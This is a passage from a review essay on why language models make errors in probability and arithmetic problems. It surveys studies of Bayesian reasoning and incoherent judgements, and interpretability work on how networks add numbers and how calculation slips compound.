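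One problem is a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show an animal and offers a switch. Switching wins two times out of three. In the variant, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, the "golden" one, which the host can't tell from the ordinary one. The host opens an unchosen door that hides a sheep, picking at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

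All three possibilities for the contestant's door have a prior of 1/3. The likelihoods come from the host's behaviour:

- If the door hides the golden sheep, the host has to show the ordinary one, so the likelihood is 1.
- If it hides the ordinary sheep, he can't show it, so the likelihood is 0.
- If it hides the car, he picks one of the two sheep at random, so the likelihood is 1/2.

The posterior for the golden sheep is therefore

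$$\frac{1/3 \times 1}{1/3 \times 1 + 1/3 \times 0 + 1/3 \times 1/2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

and the contestant should stay. Several models gave the famous answer, "switch". With fractions this simple, a slip is an unlikely explanation. Avena and colleagues suggest that the models recalled the solution to the puzzle they recognised.

Under Mu and colleagues' grading scheme, such a solution would probably have counted as having a wrong likelihood, as GPT-4's solutions to the cage problems so often did. In those problems, the solver gets the probability of each draw from the contents of a cage and only has to multiply, whereas here the solver has to work out what the host would do. A wrong likelihood is therefore good evidence of a slip only when the problem makes it obvious how to calculate it.

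Avena and colleagues also rewrote several classic paradoxes as new stories while keeping their mathematical structure. The models solved nearly all of the originals, but their scores on the new versions fell by more than 20% on average. An arithmetic weakness should affect both versions about equally. The size of the drop is uncertain because some of the stronger models still recognised the original puzzle, and a new story can be harder to follow.

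Wrong suggestions in the prompt also lowered scores, by 11% when the prompt proposed a wrong answer and by 7% when it added an invented justification. When the justification was a wrong solution that one of the models had written earlier, scores fell by 34%. A model that can solve a problem on its own may therefore abandon its method when the prompt contains a plausible alternative.

We can't work out from the gap between 0.96 and 0.59 what share of the errors were errors of principle. There are only 20 counterintuitive problems, the researchers picked them because such problems mislead people, and the wrong answers weren't sorted by type. Scores were also lower on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice versions, partly because the calculations were longer, so some of the errors are probably slips in calculation.

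### Probabilities that don't fit together

Many practical questions about probability contain no numbers. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 how likely future events were, such as a random day in England in 2025 being rainy, cold, both or either. The models had to reply with a single number, so they wrote no steps in which an error could occur.

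The researchers combined the answers into sums that must equal zero if the probabilities are coherent. One of them is

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

If a model's errors were random and averaged zero, all of these sums would average zero too. Instead, as in experiments with people, the result depended on how many terms were positive and how many were negative. Sums with equal numbers of each were near zero, those with one extra positive term were above zero, and those with two extra were higher still. Pulling every judgement towards one half produces this pattern.

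Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation called the Bayesian Sampler. It treats a judgement as if the solver had imagined N cases of an event with underlying probability θ and combined them with a symmetric prior of strength β. The average reported probability is then

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Each judgement includes an extra 0.1, and the extras cancel only when a sum has as many negative terms as positive ones.

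Pure noise can also produce this pattern, which looks like a systematic bias. Suppose the solver uses no prior and misreads one imagined case in ten, in either direction. The average report is then 0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ), which is also 0.8θ + 0.1. Zhu and Griffiths also considered a noise model like this, and the broad pattern of the answers doesn't distinguish it from the model with a prior. So an error that always leans the same way is weaker evidence of a wrong principle than it seems.

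The deviations were smaller in the larger models, but none of the four was fully coherent. More recently, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence by how much money an opponent could make from it. If a model gives a stock a 0.6 chance of rising and a 0.5 chance of not rising, an opponent can sell it two bets, one on each outcome, that each pay $1 if they win, for a total of $1.10. Exactly one bet will win, so the opponent is guaranteed a profit of $0.10, called a *Dutch book*. They calculated the largest such profit available against models' forecasts of stock returns and found substantial incoherence. It grew when the events had more logical connections, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make it ten times as large.

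The difficulty of such a test depends on whether the experimenter asks related questions in one conversation or in separate ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes both ways of collecting a model's probabilities for related future events, and treats coherence within a single conversation as the weaker requirement. A model that has already written 0.6 for an event can subtract that from 1 to get the probability that the event won't happen. Separate conversations test whether the estimates agree without that help.

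*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that the most capable models give far fewer incompatible answers when the same question comes in different forms. It suggests that some of the incoherence in weaker models arises because a model converts a single underlying estimate to numbers on a different scale for each form of question. If so, that incoherence comes from how the model reports its estimate, not from a slip or a wrong use of probability theory.

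Researchers can also look at the probabilities that the network gives to possible next words instead of the number it states. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) compares the two and finds that they often disagree. For example, a model might correctly state that the posterior for cage A is 0.231, but give "A" a probability of 0.6 when completing the sentence "The balls came from cage". A model that can apply Bayes' rule in a written solution may not follow it elsewhere.

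### Updating from the model's own prior

A forecaster has to supply the prior as well as the posterior. *BASIL* (2025) describes a way to test such forecasts without knowing the right answer. Experimenters ask the model for its prior, show it evidence, and ask for its posterior. They then compare that posterior with the one Bayes' rule would give from the model's own prior. The paper doesn't claim that these stated probabilities match anything inside the network.

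Models have done poorly on such tests. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) finds large departures from Bayes' rule. The models' priors were often more accurate than their posteriors, and in those cases the models would have done better to ignore the new evidence. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) state their conclusion in their title, *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured the direction of the errors in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* They used the next-word probabilities of small models trained only to predict text. In one example, they gave a model the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" and recorded how much it changed the odds of the model naming Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare as the speaker's favourite author. By Bayes' rule, the change in the log-odds should equal the logarithm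 of the likelihood ratio, which they took from the same model.

The two quantities were correlated, more strongly in larger models, but the changes were too small. Across the ten models in the paper's main comparison, the log-odds moved by 0.30 to 0.48 of the expected amount on average. At 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by four only about doubles them. This resembles the conservatism of some of the human subjects, but part of the shortfall may be an artefact, because random error in the measured likelihood ratios would also flatten the relationship.

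The opposite error appears in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), where models proposed batches of candidates to test and saw the results before choosing the next batch. They seem to have discarded most of their prior at the first results, and their later updates were closer to what Bayes' rule requires. By contrast, models playing against an opponent in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires at first, but less so as the interaction went on.

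So small text predictors underreact to evidence about authors, while models in a biochemical search overreact to test results. Arithmetic slips can't easily explain why the errors lean in opposite directions on the two tasks. But the studies use different models and measure belief differently, so they don't show that a single model makes both errors.

### Errors in mathematics generally

Researchers can count both slips and errors of principle in the same set of solutions to mathematics problems. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida classified by hand the errors of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a conventional model from 2024, on 583 problems it had answered wrongly. The problems come from the test set of MATH, which ranges from school to early university level.

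| Type of error | Count |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood the problem | 185 |
| Wrong mathematical concept | 32 |
| Arithmetic or algebra | 135 |
| Logic or reasoning | 230 |
| Other | 52 |

The counts add up to 634 because some solutions contain more than one type of error. Arithmetic and algebra account for 21.3% of these 634 errors. The paper reports their share of all errors as 23.2%, but that is their share of the 583 problems.

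Even that share needs adjusting. In 69 cases the model misread a figure, table or graph, which is a poor test of a model that only reads text. In another 15 the model was right or the official answer was wrong. Excluding these cases raises the share of arithmetic and algebra errors to about 25%. The model also reached the right result but wrote down something else in 37 solutions, like the GPT response that calculated 0.622 for cage A and named cage B. Counting these as slips in a loose sense brings the share to 31%. But 31 of the 135 arithmetic errors are miscounts of the elements in a set, and a solver can miscount because of confusion about what to include.

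By any of these counts, most of the errors are in understanding or reasoning. The most common error was applying a theorem whose conditions didn't hold, which happened 77 times. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern on the cage problems, where it often got likelihoods wrong but rarely ignored priors.

The two studies sampled their solutions differently, though. Mu and colleagues graded solutions with both right and wrong answers, and a slip often didn't change the choice of cage. Yoshida and colleagues looked only at wrong answers, so they missed every slip in a solution that still reached the right answer. They also limited solutions to 1,024 tokens and dropped those that never reached an answer. Long solutions have more places for a slip, so this may have lowered their count of slips further.

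*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz et al., 2022) gives a similar breakdown for Minerva, Google's mathematics model, with 82 reasoning errors and 70 calculation errors. The later study reports 230 and 135. Because the categories and samples differ, this is only weak evidence that the share of calculation errors fell, but it doesn't show that they came to dominate as models improved.

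Yoshida and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors of principle by adding a checklist to the prompt. It included items such as whether the model had used every condition and checked the requirements of each theorem, but it didn't mention arithmetic. On 4,300 problems, Llama's average number of wrong answers fell only from 1,111 to 1,079, while the average for Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, fell from 692 to 443. The scoring counted correct answers in an unexpected format as wrong, so some of these gains may come from better formatting.

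### Two readings of the cage results

One interpretation is that calculation slips are the errors that remain once a model knows the method. GPT-3.5 usually ignored the prior and GPT-4 almost never did, but both got the likelihood wrong about equally often. The results on BLInD's two-event problems also fit this interpretation, because worked examples didn't help GPT-4 and all of its improvement came from using Python. If this holds generally, better models should stop making errors of principle on harder tasks too, and slips should make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

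On the other reading, slips dominated because the cage problem gives the model the method. Changing the task should then change the mix of errors even if the model stays the same. This happened in BLInD, where using Python removed all of GPT-4's errors on problems with two events and none on problems with ten. It also fits the results of Avena and colleagues, where the models they tested did well on textbook exercises and much worse on counterintuitive ones.

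The second reading has better evidence because these comparisons hold the model fixed. The first still describes GPT-4 on small, explicit problems, and the greater coherence of larger models suggests that errors of principle become rarer as models grow. But the models that Avena and colleagues tested still seem to make such errors. They averaged 0.96 on textbook exercises, so they can have made few slips there, and their failures on the golden-sheep problem involved hardly any arithmetic.

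Calculation slips are most likely to outnumber errors of principle when a problem states every number, has few variables, is the standard exercise it appears to be, and requires multiplying awkward fractions. Errors of principle become more likely when the model has to derive the likelihood from a description of how someone behaves, when a familiar story suggests the wrong answer, or when the model has to supply the prior. A large network of events adds a separate difficulty, because the model has to plan the calculation as well as carry it out.

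In the cage problem, the experimenter draws the balls, but outside the laboratory a solver often has to choose which evidence to collect as well as combine it. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, tests the two skills separately and finds that extended reasoning greatly improves how models combine evidence but only modestly improves how they choose it.

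## How a model does a sum and how it explains it

When GPT-4 wrote down a wrong likelihood, Mu and colleagues could see the number but not the computation behind it. Outside researchers can't examine the network's computation because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's weights. They have instead studied smaller open models on much easier sums, and Anthropic has studied one of its own commercial models. In each case the researchers read or change the network's *activations*, the numbers each layer passes on while the model processes a text.

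### Numbers as tokens

Before a model does any arithmetic, software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark note in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that GPT-J has a single token for every whole number up to 361, Pythia-6.9B up to 557, and Llama 3.1 8B up to 999. Google's Gemma 2 gives each digit its own token.

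Both schemes make arithmetic harder. Llama receives the 729 in 8/729 as one symbol, and only training can teach it that this symbol ends in a 9 and is slightly smaller than 730. Gemma receives the digits, but it has to write an answer from left to right, while carrying runs from right to left. In 365 + 438 = 803, the first digit is 8 rather than 7 because 65 + 38 is more than 100, so the network has to allow for that carry before it writes the last two digits.

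Most studies avoid the second problem by using only sums in which the two numbers and the answer are single tokens. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) limits its arithmetic experiments to a Llama model because GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens. These studies' findings therefore describe how a network produces one short number in one pass, and don't cover the seven-digit numbers in the GPT solutions to the cage problem.

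### Why powers are harder than sums

Each digit in the sum of two numbers depends on one digit from each number and a carry of 0 or 1. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine products of single digits. The middle digits of the answer depend on several of these products, and the carries can be much larger than 1. For two n-digit numbers, the work grows roughly in proportion to n for addition and n² for multiplication.

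Computing a power also takes several steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. To get 3⁶, a solver can square 3 to get 9, multiply by 3 to get 27, and square that to get 729. A network can skip these steps if it has memorised the result, which is plausible for 729 but less plausible for 0.4³ × 0.6⁴ = 0.0082944, one of the likelihoods that a GPT model got wrong.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on Google DeepMind's definition of opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. A model that writes the intermediate result "27" before the answer "729" breaks one long hidden chain into two shorter ones.

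Researchers know much more about addition than about the other operations. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested multiplication only by 1.5, and GPT-J answered correctly for 80% of the even numbers up to 98. The other main study of open models includes multiplication, but only with results up to 1,000. Applying this research to a product of several awkward fractions therefore means inferring from easier cases.

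### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a model does a single sum. It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

A single neuron in such a network usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the first, using 30 million *features* in place of its neurons. Only a few features are active at any time, and many have a recognisable meaning. To interpret the arithmetic features, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. They then drew an *attribution graph* for a particular prompt, showing which features contributed to which others and to the answer.

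The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths that run in parallel:

1. Some features respond to the approximate size of each number, and others respond to its last digit.
2. On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. This one feeds a feature for sums near 92.
3. On the last-digit path, a feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds a feature for adding such a number. This helps to activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which in turn activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
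4. The features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" together raise the score of 95, and the model writes 95.

The rough path doesn't need to be accurate. Among the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, and any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer.

Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup table because it works like an entry in the table of one-digit sums that children memorise. It is also active in text where no sum is written out. In a list of astronomical measurements where earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, the model predicts that a period starting at minute 6 will end at minute 45. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995 from the volume number 36, in effect by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good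 evidence that the feature sets the last digit, because they made the change in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, not in the imitation.

Interventions on 36 + 59 gave less consistent results. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, which has the same last digit as 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

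### The model's account of the sum

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens as 3 + 5 + 1. They also computed the graph for the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before.

The explanation gives a correct way to add 36 and 59, and every number in it is right. But it lacks procedural accuracy, because it describes adding the tens and a carried 1, while the graph shows a rough estimate of the whole sum. Checking only the arithmetic wouldn't reveal this. The explanation is still partly accurate, since the network also combines a 6 with a 9 to get the last digit.

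Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the way the model learns. Its training text contains many explanations of addition, and it learns to write similar ones. It learns to add because training adjusts the network in whatever way makes its predictions more accurate. These are separate processes, and the model can learn to explain addition without gaining any access to the method it uses to add.

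The model wrote this explanation after its answer. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, it might have used those numbers to reach the answer. Whether models use such written steps is a separate question, which experiments on whole chains of thought address. Even if the model had used them, the text would not show how the network got from "6 + 9 =" to "15".

The same is true of each product in a solution to the cage problem. If a product is wrong, we can find the line with the error, but that line is weak evidence of what went wrong in the network.

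### What an attribution graph can establish

An attribution graph describes the imitation, which differs from the original model on every prompt. The researchers add the difference back as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. They also copy the original's pattern of which positions in the text pass information to which others, so the graph doesn't explain that pattern. They then remove the weaker connections and group similar features by hand. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

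The graph is therefore a hypothesis, and the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. A successful test can show that a feature affects the answer to a particular prompt, but not that the graph is complete. The network may compute a carry even if none appears in the graph.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a more specific problem with the kind of imitation that Anthropic used. In a small artificial network whose workings the researchers knew, the imitation sometimes replaced a long chain of dependent steps with several short paths added together, while still giving the right outputs. The pressure to keep few features active encouraged this replacement. The paper has only preliminary evidence that this happens in real language models.

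This distortion matters for 36 + 59 because the carry from the ones has to be worked out before the tens digit. It could make a longer calculation look like two short parallel paths. It's unlikely to be the whole explanation, because two studies that examined other models, without using an imitation network, also found no column-by-column procedure.

### A bag of rules or a clock

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Using *activation patching*, they ran a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", replaced the activations of one component with those from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. The change is large when the component matters a lot for the calculation.

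The important components formed a *circuit*, a small part of the network that accounts for most of its performance on a task. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) copied the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. Blocks of neurons in the middle and later layers then produced the answer there. When the researchers set everything outside this circuit to its average activation, the correct answer kept 96% of its score on their measure. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation.

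Each of these neurons seemed to follow a simple rule. One was active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the answer fit some other pattern. The model answers 158 for 226 − 68 because many rules each raise the score of 158 slightly, though no single rule gives that answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules are independent and have no fixed order.

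To test this, they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and it generally fell further on sums the rule covered than on other sums. It didn't fall to zero, partly because several other rules still supported each answer. When they switched off neurons from all the rules that applied to a particular sum, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from other rules.

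Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how the network represents numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that they could approximate the activations for a number a by a fixed linear transformation of nine quantities:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad \text{for } T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

The first quantity grows with the number. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, and T is how far one must count to return to the same point. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 36, 46 and 56 share a point because they end in the same digit. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole representation a generalised helix.

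Adding the angles of two numbers on a circle gives the angle of their sum. On the circle with T = 10, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the point for 5. On the circle with T = 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn make 0.95, the point for 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name taken from earlier work on very small networks.

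They also tested the helix by patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activations for that number with those the helix predicts for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 with the real activations and 3.09 with activations predicted by a polynomial. Patching other components suggested that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then appear to build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 appear to turn it into scores for possible answers.

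The two accounts overlap. In both, the calculation happens in the middle and later layers, at the last position of the prompt. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 can be described as a rule, as in one account, or as a point on a circle, as in the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku's last-digit features would fit either description.

The two papers differ on whether models add with an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a network that represents two numbers as helices, constructs a helix for their sum and reads out the answer. Nikankin and colleagues describe many rules that happen to agree on the right answer, and treat the periodic patterns found in earlier research as only part of the mechanism. Neither paper fully establishes its central claim. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't determine how the network turns two helices into a third, and when they replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most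 important neurons with the values their helix formula predicts, the model kept only about 75% of its performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule, but they chose the types of rule themselves and accepted matches as low as just over 60%.

Different models may also add in different ways. The helix for the sum explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think that Llama probably uses additional methods. A model that reads single digits, such as Gemma 2, must do something else to combine them into a number. Nikankin and colleagues also note that the method may depend on the model, because column addition needs separate digits and none of the models they studied receives them.

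*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which replaces the numbers or the operator inside the network during a calculation, concludes that there is still no unified understanding of how models do arithmetic. Two other papers examine how widely a model shares its arithmetic circuits. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares sums in symbols, words and code. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) tests whether the circuits for language and arithmetic are separate, using causal tests across tasks and measuring how many components the circuits share. These studies bear on whether findings about "36 + 59 =" carry over to a sum in the middle of a written solution that uses Bayes' rule.

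### Why wrong sums are often off by ten

If a model adds by combining a rough size with an exact last digit, its wrong answers should be off by a multiple of 10. Suppose the rough path had put 36 + 59 near 89. The closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, so the model would have given an answer 10 too small.

GPT-J got 19.5% of the two-number sums wrong. A little over half of its wrong answers were numbers, and of these, 45.7% were 10 too small and 27.9% were 10 too large.

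GPT-J's addition errors don't seem to come from forgetting to carry the 1, the mistake a teacher would suspect if a pupil wrote 36 + 59 = 85. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested that explanation. If GPT-J were dropping carries, its answers should be 10 too small mostly when the last digits add up to 10 or more. But the last digits added up to 10 or more no more often for those errors than for others. They conclude that carrying isn't the problem, which is a little strong for a test that only failed to find a difference. However, a dropped carry also can't explain the answers that are 10 too large.

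They found a better explanation in the scores GPT-J gives to possible answers, which rise and fall with a period of 10. If 95 is correct, 85 and 105 also score highly. Overall, the scores decrease slightly as the numbers get larger, which favours 85 over 105 and fits the finding that more answers are too small than too large.

Nikankin and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion about Llama 3 8B by comparing 50 sums that it got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the sums it got wrong, although the researchers had expected that there might be too few. The rules' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker in those sums, and it wasn't strong enough for the model to get them right.

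In the cage problem, the GPT solution with a slightly wrong denominator may contain an error of this kind. The model wrote 4,200,459 instead of 4,207,059, so the first three digits and the last two are right. A network that estimates the size of the sum and works out the final digits separately could make this mistake, but so could other processes. Nobody has traced such a long sum through a GPT model.

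A small error in one addition can't explain the larger errors in the GPT solutions, such as the missing factor of 1/3. Those errors could come from a skipped step or from an operation that these studies don't cover.

### Reading the right answer when the model writes a wrong one

If the last stage of the calculation is often at fault, the network may contain the right result when the model writes a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) looked for the right result with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a quantity from a model's activations.

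The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, 800 sums of two three-digit numbers, half of which it got wrong. They recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the answer. One set of probes learned to predict from these activations which digit Gemma was about to write, and another set learned to predict the correct digit. Gemma writes one digit at a time, so the probes had to predict only the first digit, where most of the errors were.

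In the last layers, both sets of probes were right more than 90% of the time. A simple linear probe failed, but one that read the digit as an angle on a circle did well, which fits the helix. Half of Gemma's answers were wrong, so the second set's accuracy can't come only from the sums Gemma got right. Even with a perfect score on those, a probe would have to read the correct digit on about 80% of the others to reach 90% overall.

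However, the activations also contain the two numbers, so the probe might have learned to add them instead of reading the model's sum. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the digits of the two numbers at layer 5, which they did with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes could read the correct sum accurately only in much later layers. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have been able to give the sum as soon as the two numbers were readable.

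This check makes it less likely that the probes were doing the addition themselves, but it doesn't rule it out, because later layers may hold the numbers in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues find it more plausible that the activations hold partial, noisy information about the result than a clean copy of it. They suggest that a probe can refine this information and that the model's output stage doesn't fully use it. So the right result can be partly present in the activations when the model writes a wrong one, at least for the first digit of a sum in a small model.

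A difference between the two predictions suggests that the model is about to make a mistake, so comparing them can detect errors. The best detectors were right nearly 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sun and colleagues then applied detectors trained on bare sums to written solutions of addition-only word problems that wrote each step as an equation. The detectors were still about 85% accurate, which suggests that the network represents a sum in much the same way whether the sum stands alone or is part of a chain of thought.

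The researchers also used a detector to choose which steps the model should correct. It flagged 200 of 685 steps, and 178 of those 200 were wrong. When the researchers told the model that a step looked suspicious and had it redo that step, it corrected at most 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%). With most wordings of the message, it left all 22 correct steps unchanged. The model's second attempts therefore rarely benefited from whatever information the probes had found. A probe shows that a trained classifier can extract information, but the model may not be able to use it.

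The main experiments cover only addition in one small model. Sun and colleagues report consistent results for subtraction and for a second model, Microsoft's Phi-3, but leave open whether the results extend to multiplication and division. No comparable test shows whether GPT-4 had the right likelihood in its activations when it wrote a wrong one.

### Arithmetic without written steps

A network can do more than one operation in a single pass. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of code containing (4 + 5) * 3, and it correctly continued with 27, although no 9 appeared in the text. The features for 4 + 5 raised the score of 9 as an answer, as they would for a bare sum. Because other features indicated that a multiplication followed, the features for 4 + 5 also fed into a part of the network that used 9 as an intermediate result.

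Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how far this ability goes in current models in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (December 2025). The models had to answer easy mathematics problems immediately. A model's *time horizon* is the time a person typically needs for problems that the model solves half of the time. The human times were estimates from Claude Opus 4.5, so the trend across models is more informative than the number of minutes.

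*Think Fast* (2026) extends the method to 43 benchmarks from several domains. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the time horizon without written steps doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the domain. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, found that the time horizon doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as the overall trend without written steps. The two trends separated after GPT-4. Redwood Research thinks this is because most of the progress since then has come from reasoning in text, and less from what a model can do in one pass.

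If this is right, a recent model that solves the cage problem reliably may get much of its advantage over GPT-4 from writing more and smaller steps. The comparison is inexact because the two trends come from different kinds of task. Some questions in the 43 benchmarks also test factual recall, which may account for part of the growth without written steps.

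## How slips accumulate and when they change the answer

Writing a calculation out in smaller steps makes each step easier, but it also gives the model more places to slip. Suppose a solution takes n operations and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole calculation is right is then

$$p^n$$

At p = 0.98 and n = 15 this is about 0.74, so a model that slips once in fifty operations spoils about one solution in four. Setting pⁿ equal to a success rate s and solving for n gives the length at which a share s of the solutions is still right:

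$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per operation | Chance that 15 operations are all right | Length at which half of the solutions are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 46% | 14 operations |
| 98% | 74% | 34 |
| 99% | 86% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98.5% | 693 |

When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles this length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to argue that tiny gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks.

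The formula can also be used to estimate accuracy per operation from the overall error rate. GPT-4 had a likelihood error in 67.8% of its graded responses to the cage problems, and GPT-4o in 13.6%. Calculating the two likelihoods takes six operations: four powers and two products. If slips were independent and equally likely in each operation, GPT-4 would have got about 83% of the operations right and GPT-4o about 98%. These estimates are rough, partly because the grader also counted missing calculations as errors.

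The independence assumption does not hold in real solutions. A model may repeat the same mistake on every attempt, make more mistakes after it has made one, or find and correct a mistake.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

A model can fail on a long task because its plan is bad or because it makes mistakes in carrying the plan out. Sinha and colleagues ruled out the first cause by supplying the plan and the facts. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn of a conversation they sent one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. If the first word is "alarm", which stands for 88, and the second is "coach", which stands for −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

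In the main experiment, the models had to reply without written reasoning. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant success rate of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but first-turn accuracy was much higher, which suggests that the error rate rose. Sinha and colleagues checked this by scoring each turn on whether the model had added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure also fell over the conversation.

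The models did the lookup and the addition almost perfectly when each was the whole task. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers they were given, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones, varying how many were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Wrong replies in the history lowered it further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history, but they also got worse as the share of wrong replies rose. The researchers call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that a network trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of errors with more errors.

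Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3's thinking mode, where accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier reply was wrong. Asking the models to check their previous total at each turn worked less well, and they sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

The researchers also measured how many words a model could process in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 could process no more than six. With it, the limit rose to 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. The compounding formula implies that GPT-5 made about one uncorrected slip per 10,000 steps.

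### Inherited errors and new ones

After one slip, later lines can be wrong even if they contain no new slip. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) separated these cases in *Faith and Fate* by drawing each calculation as a graph in which every value depends on earlier values. A *local error* is a wrong operation on correct inputs, and a *propagation error* is a correct operation on wrong inputs. In solutions by GPT-4 and a specially trained GPT-3, propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. The GPT response that wrote 32/243 instead of 32/729 has one local error, and the odds it then calculated are a propagation error.

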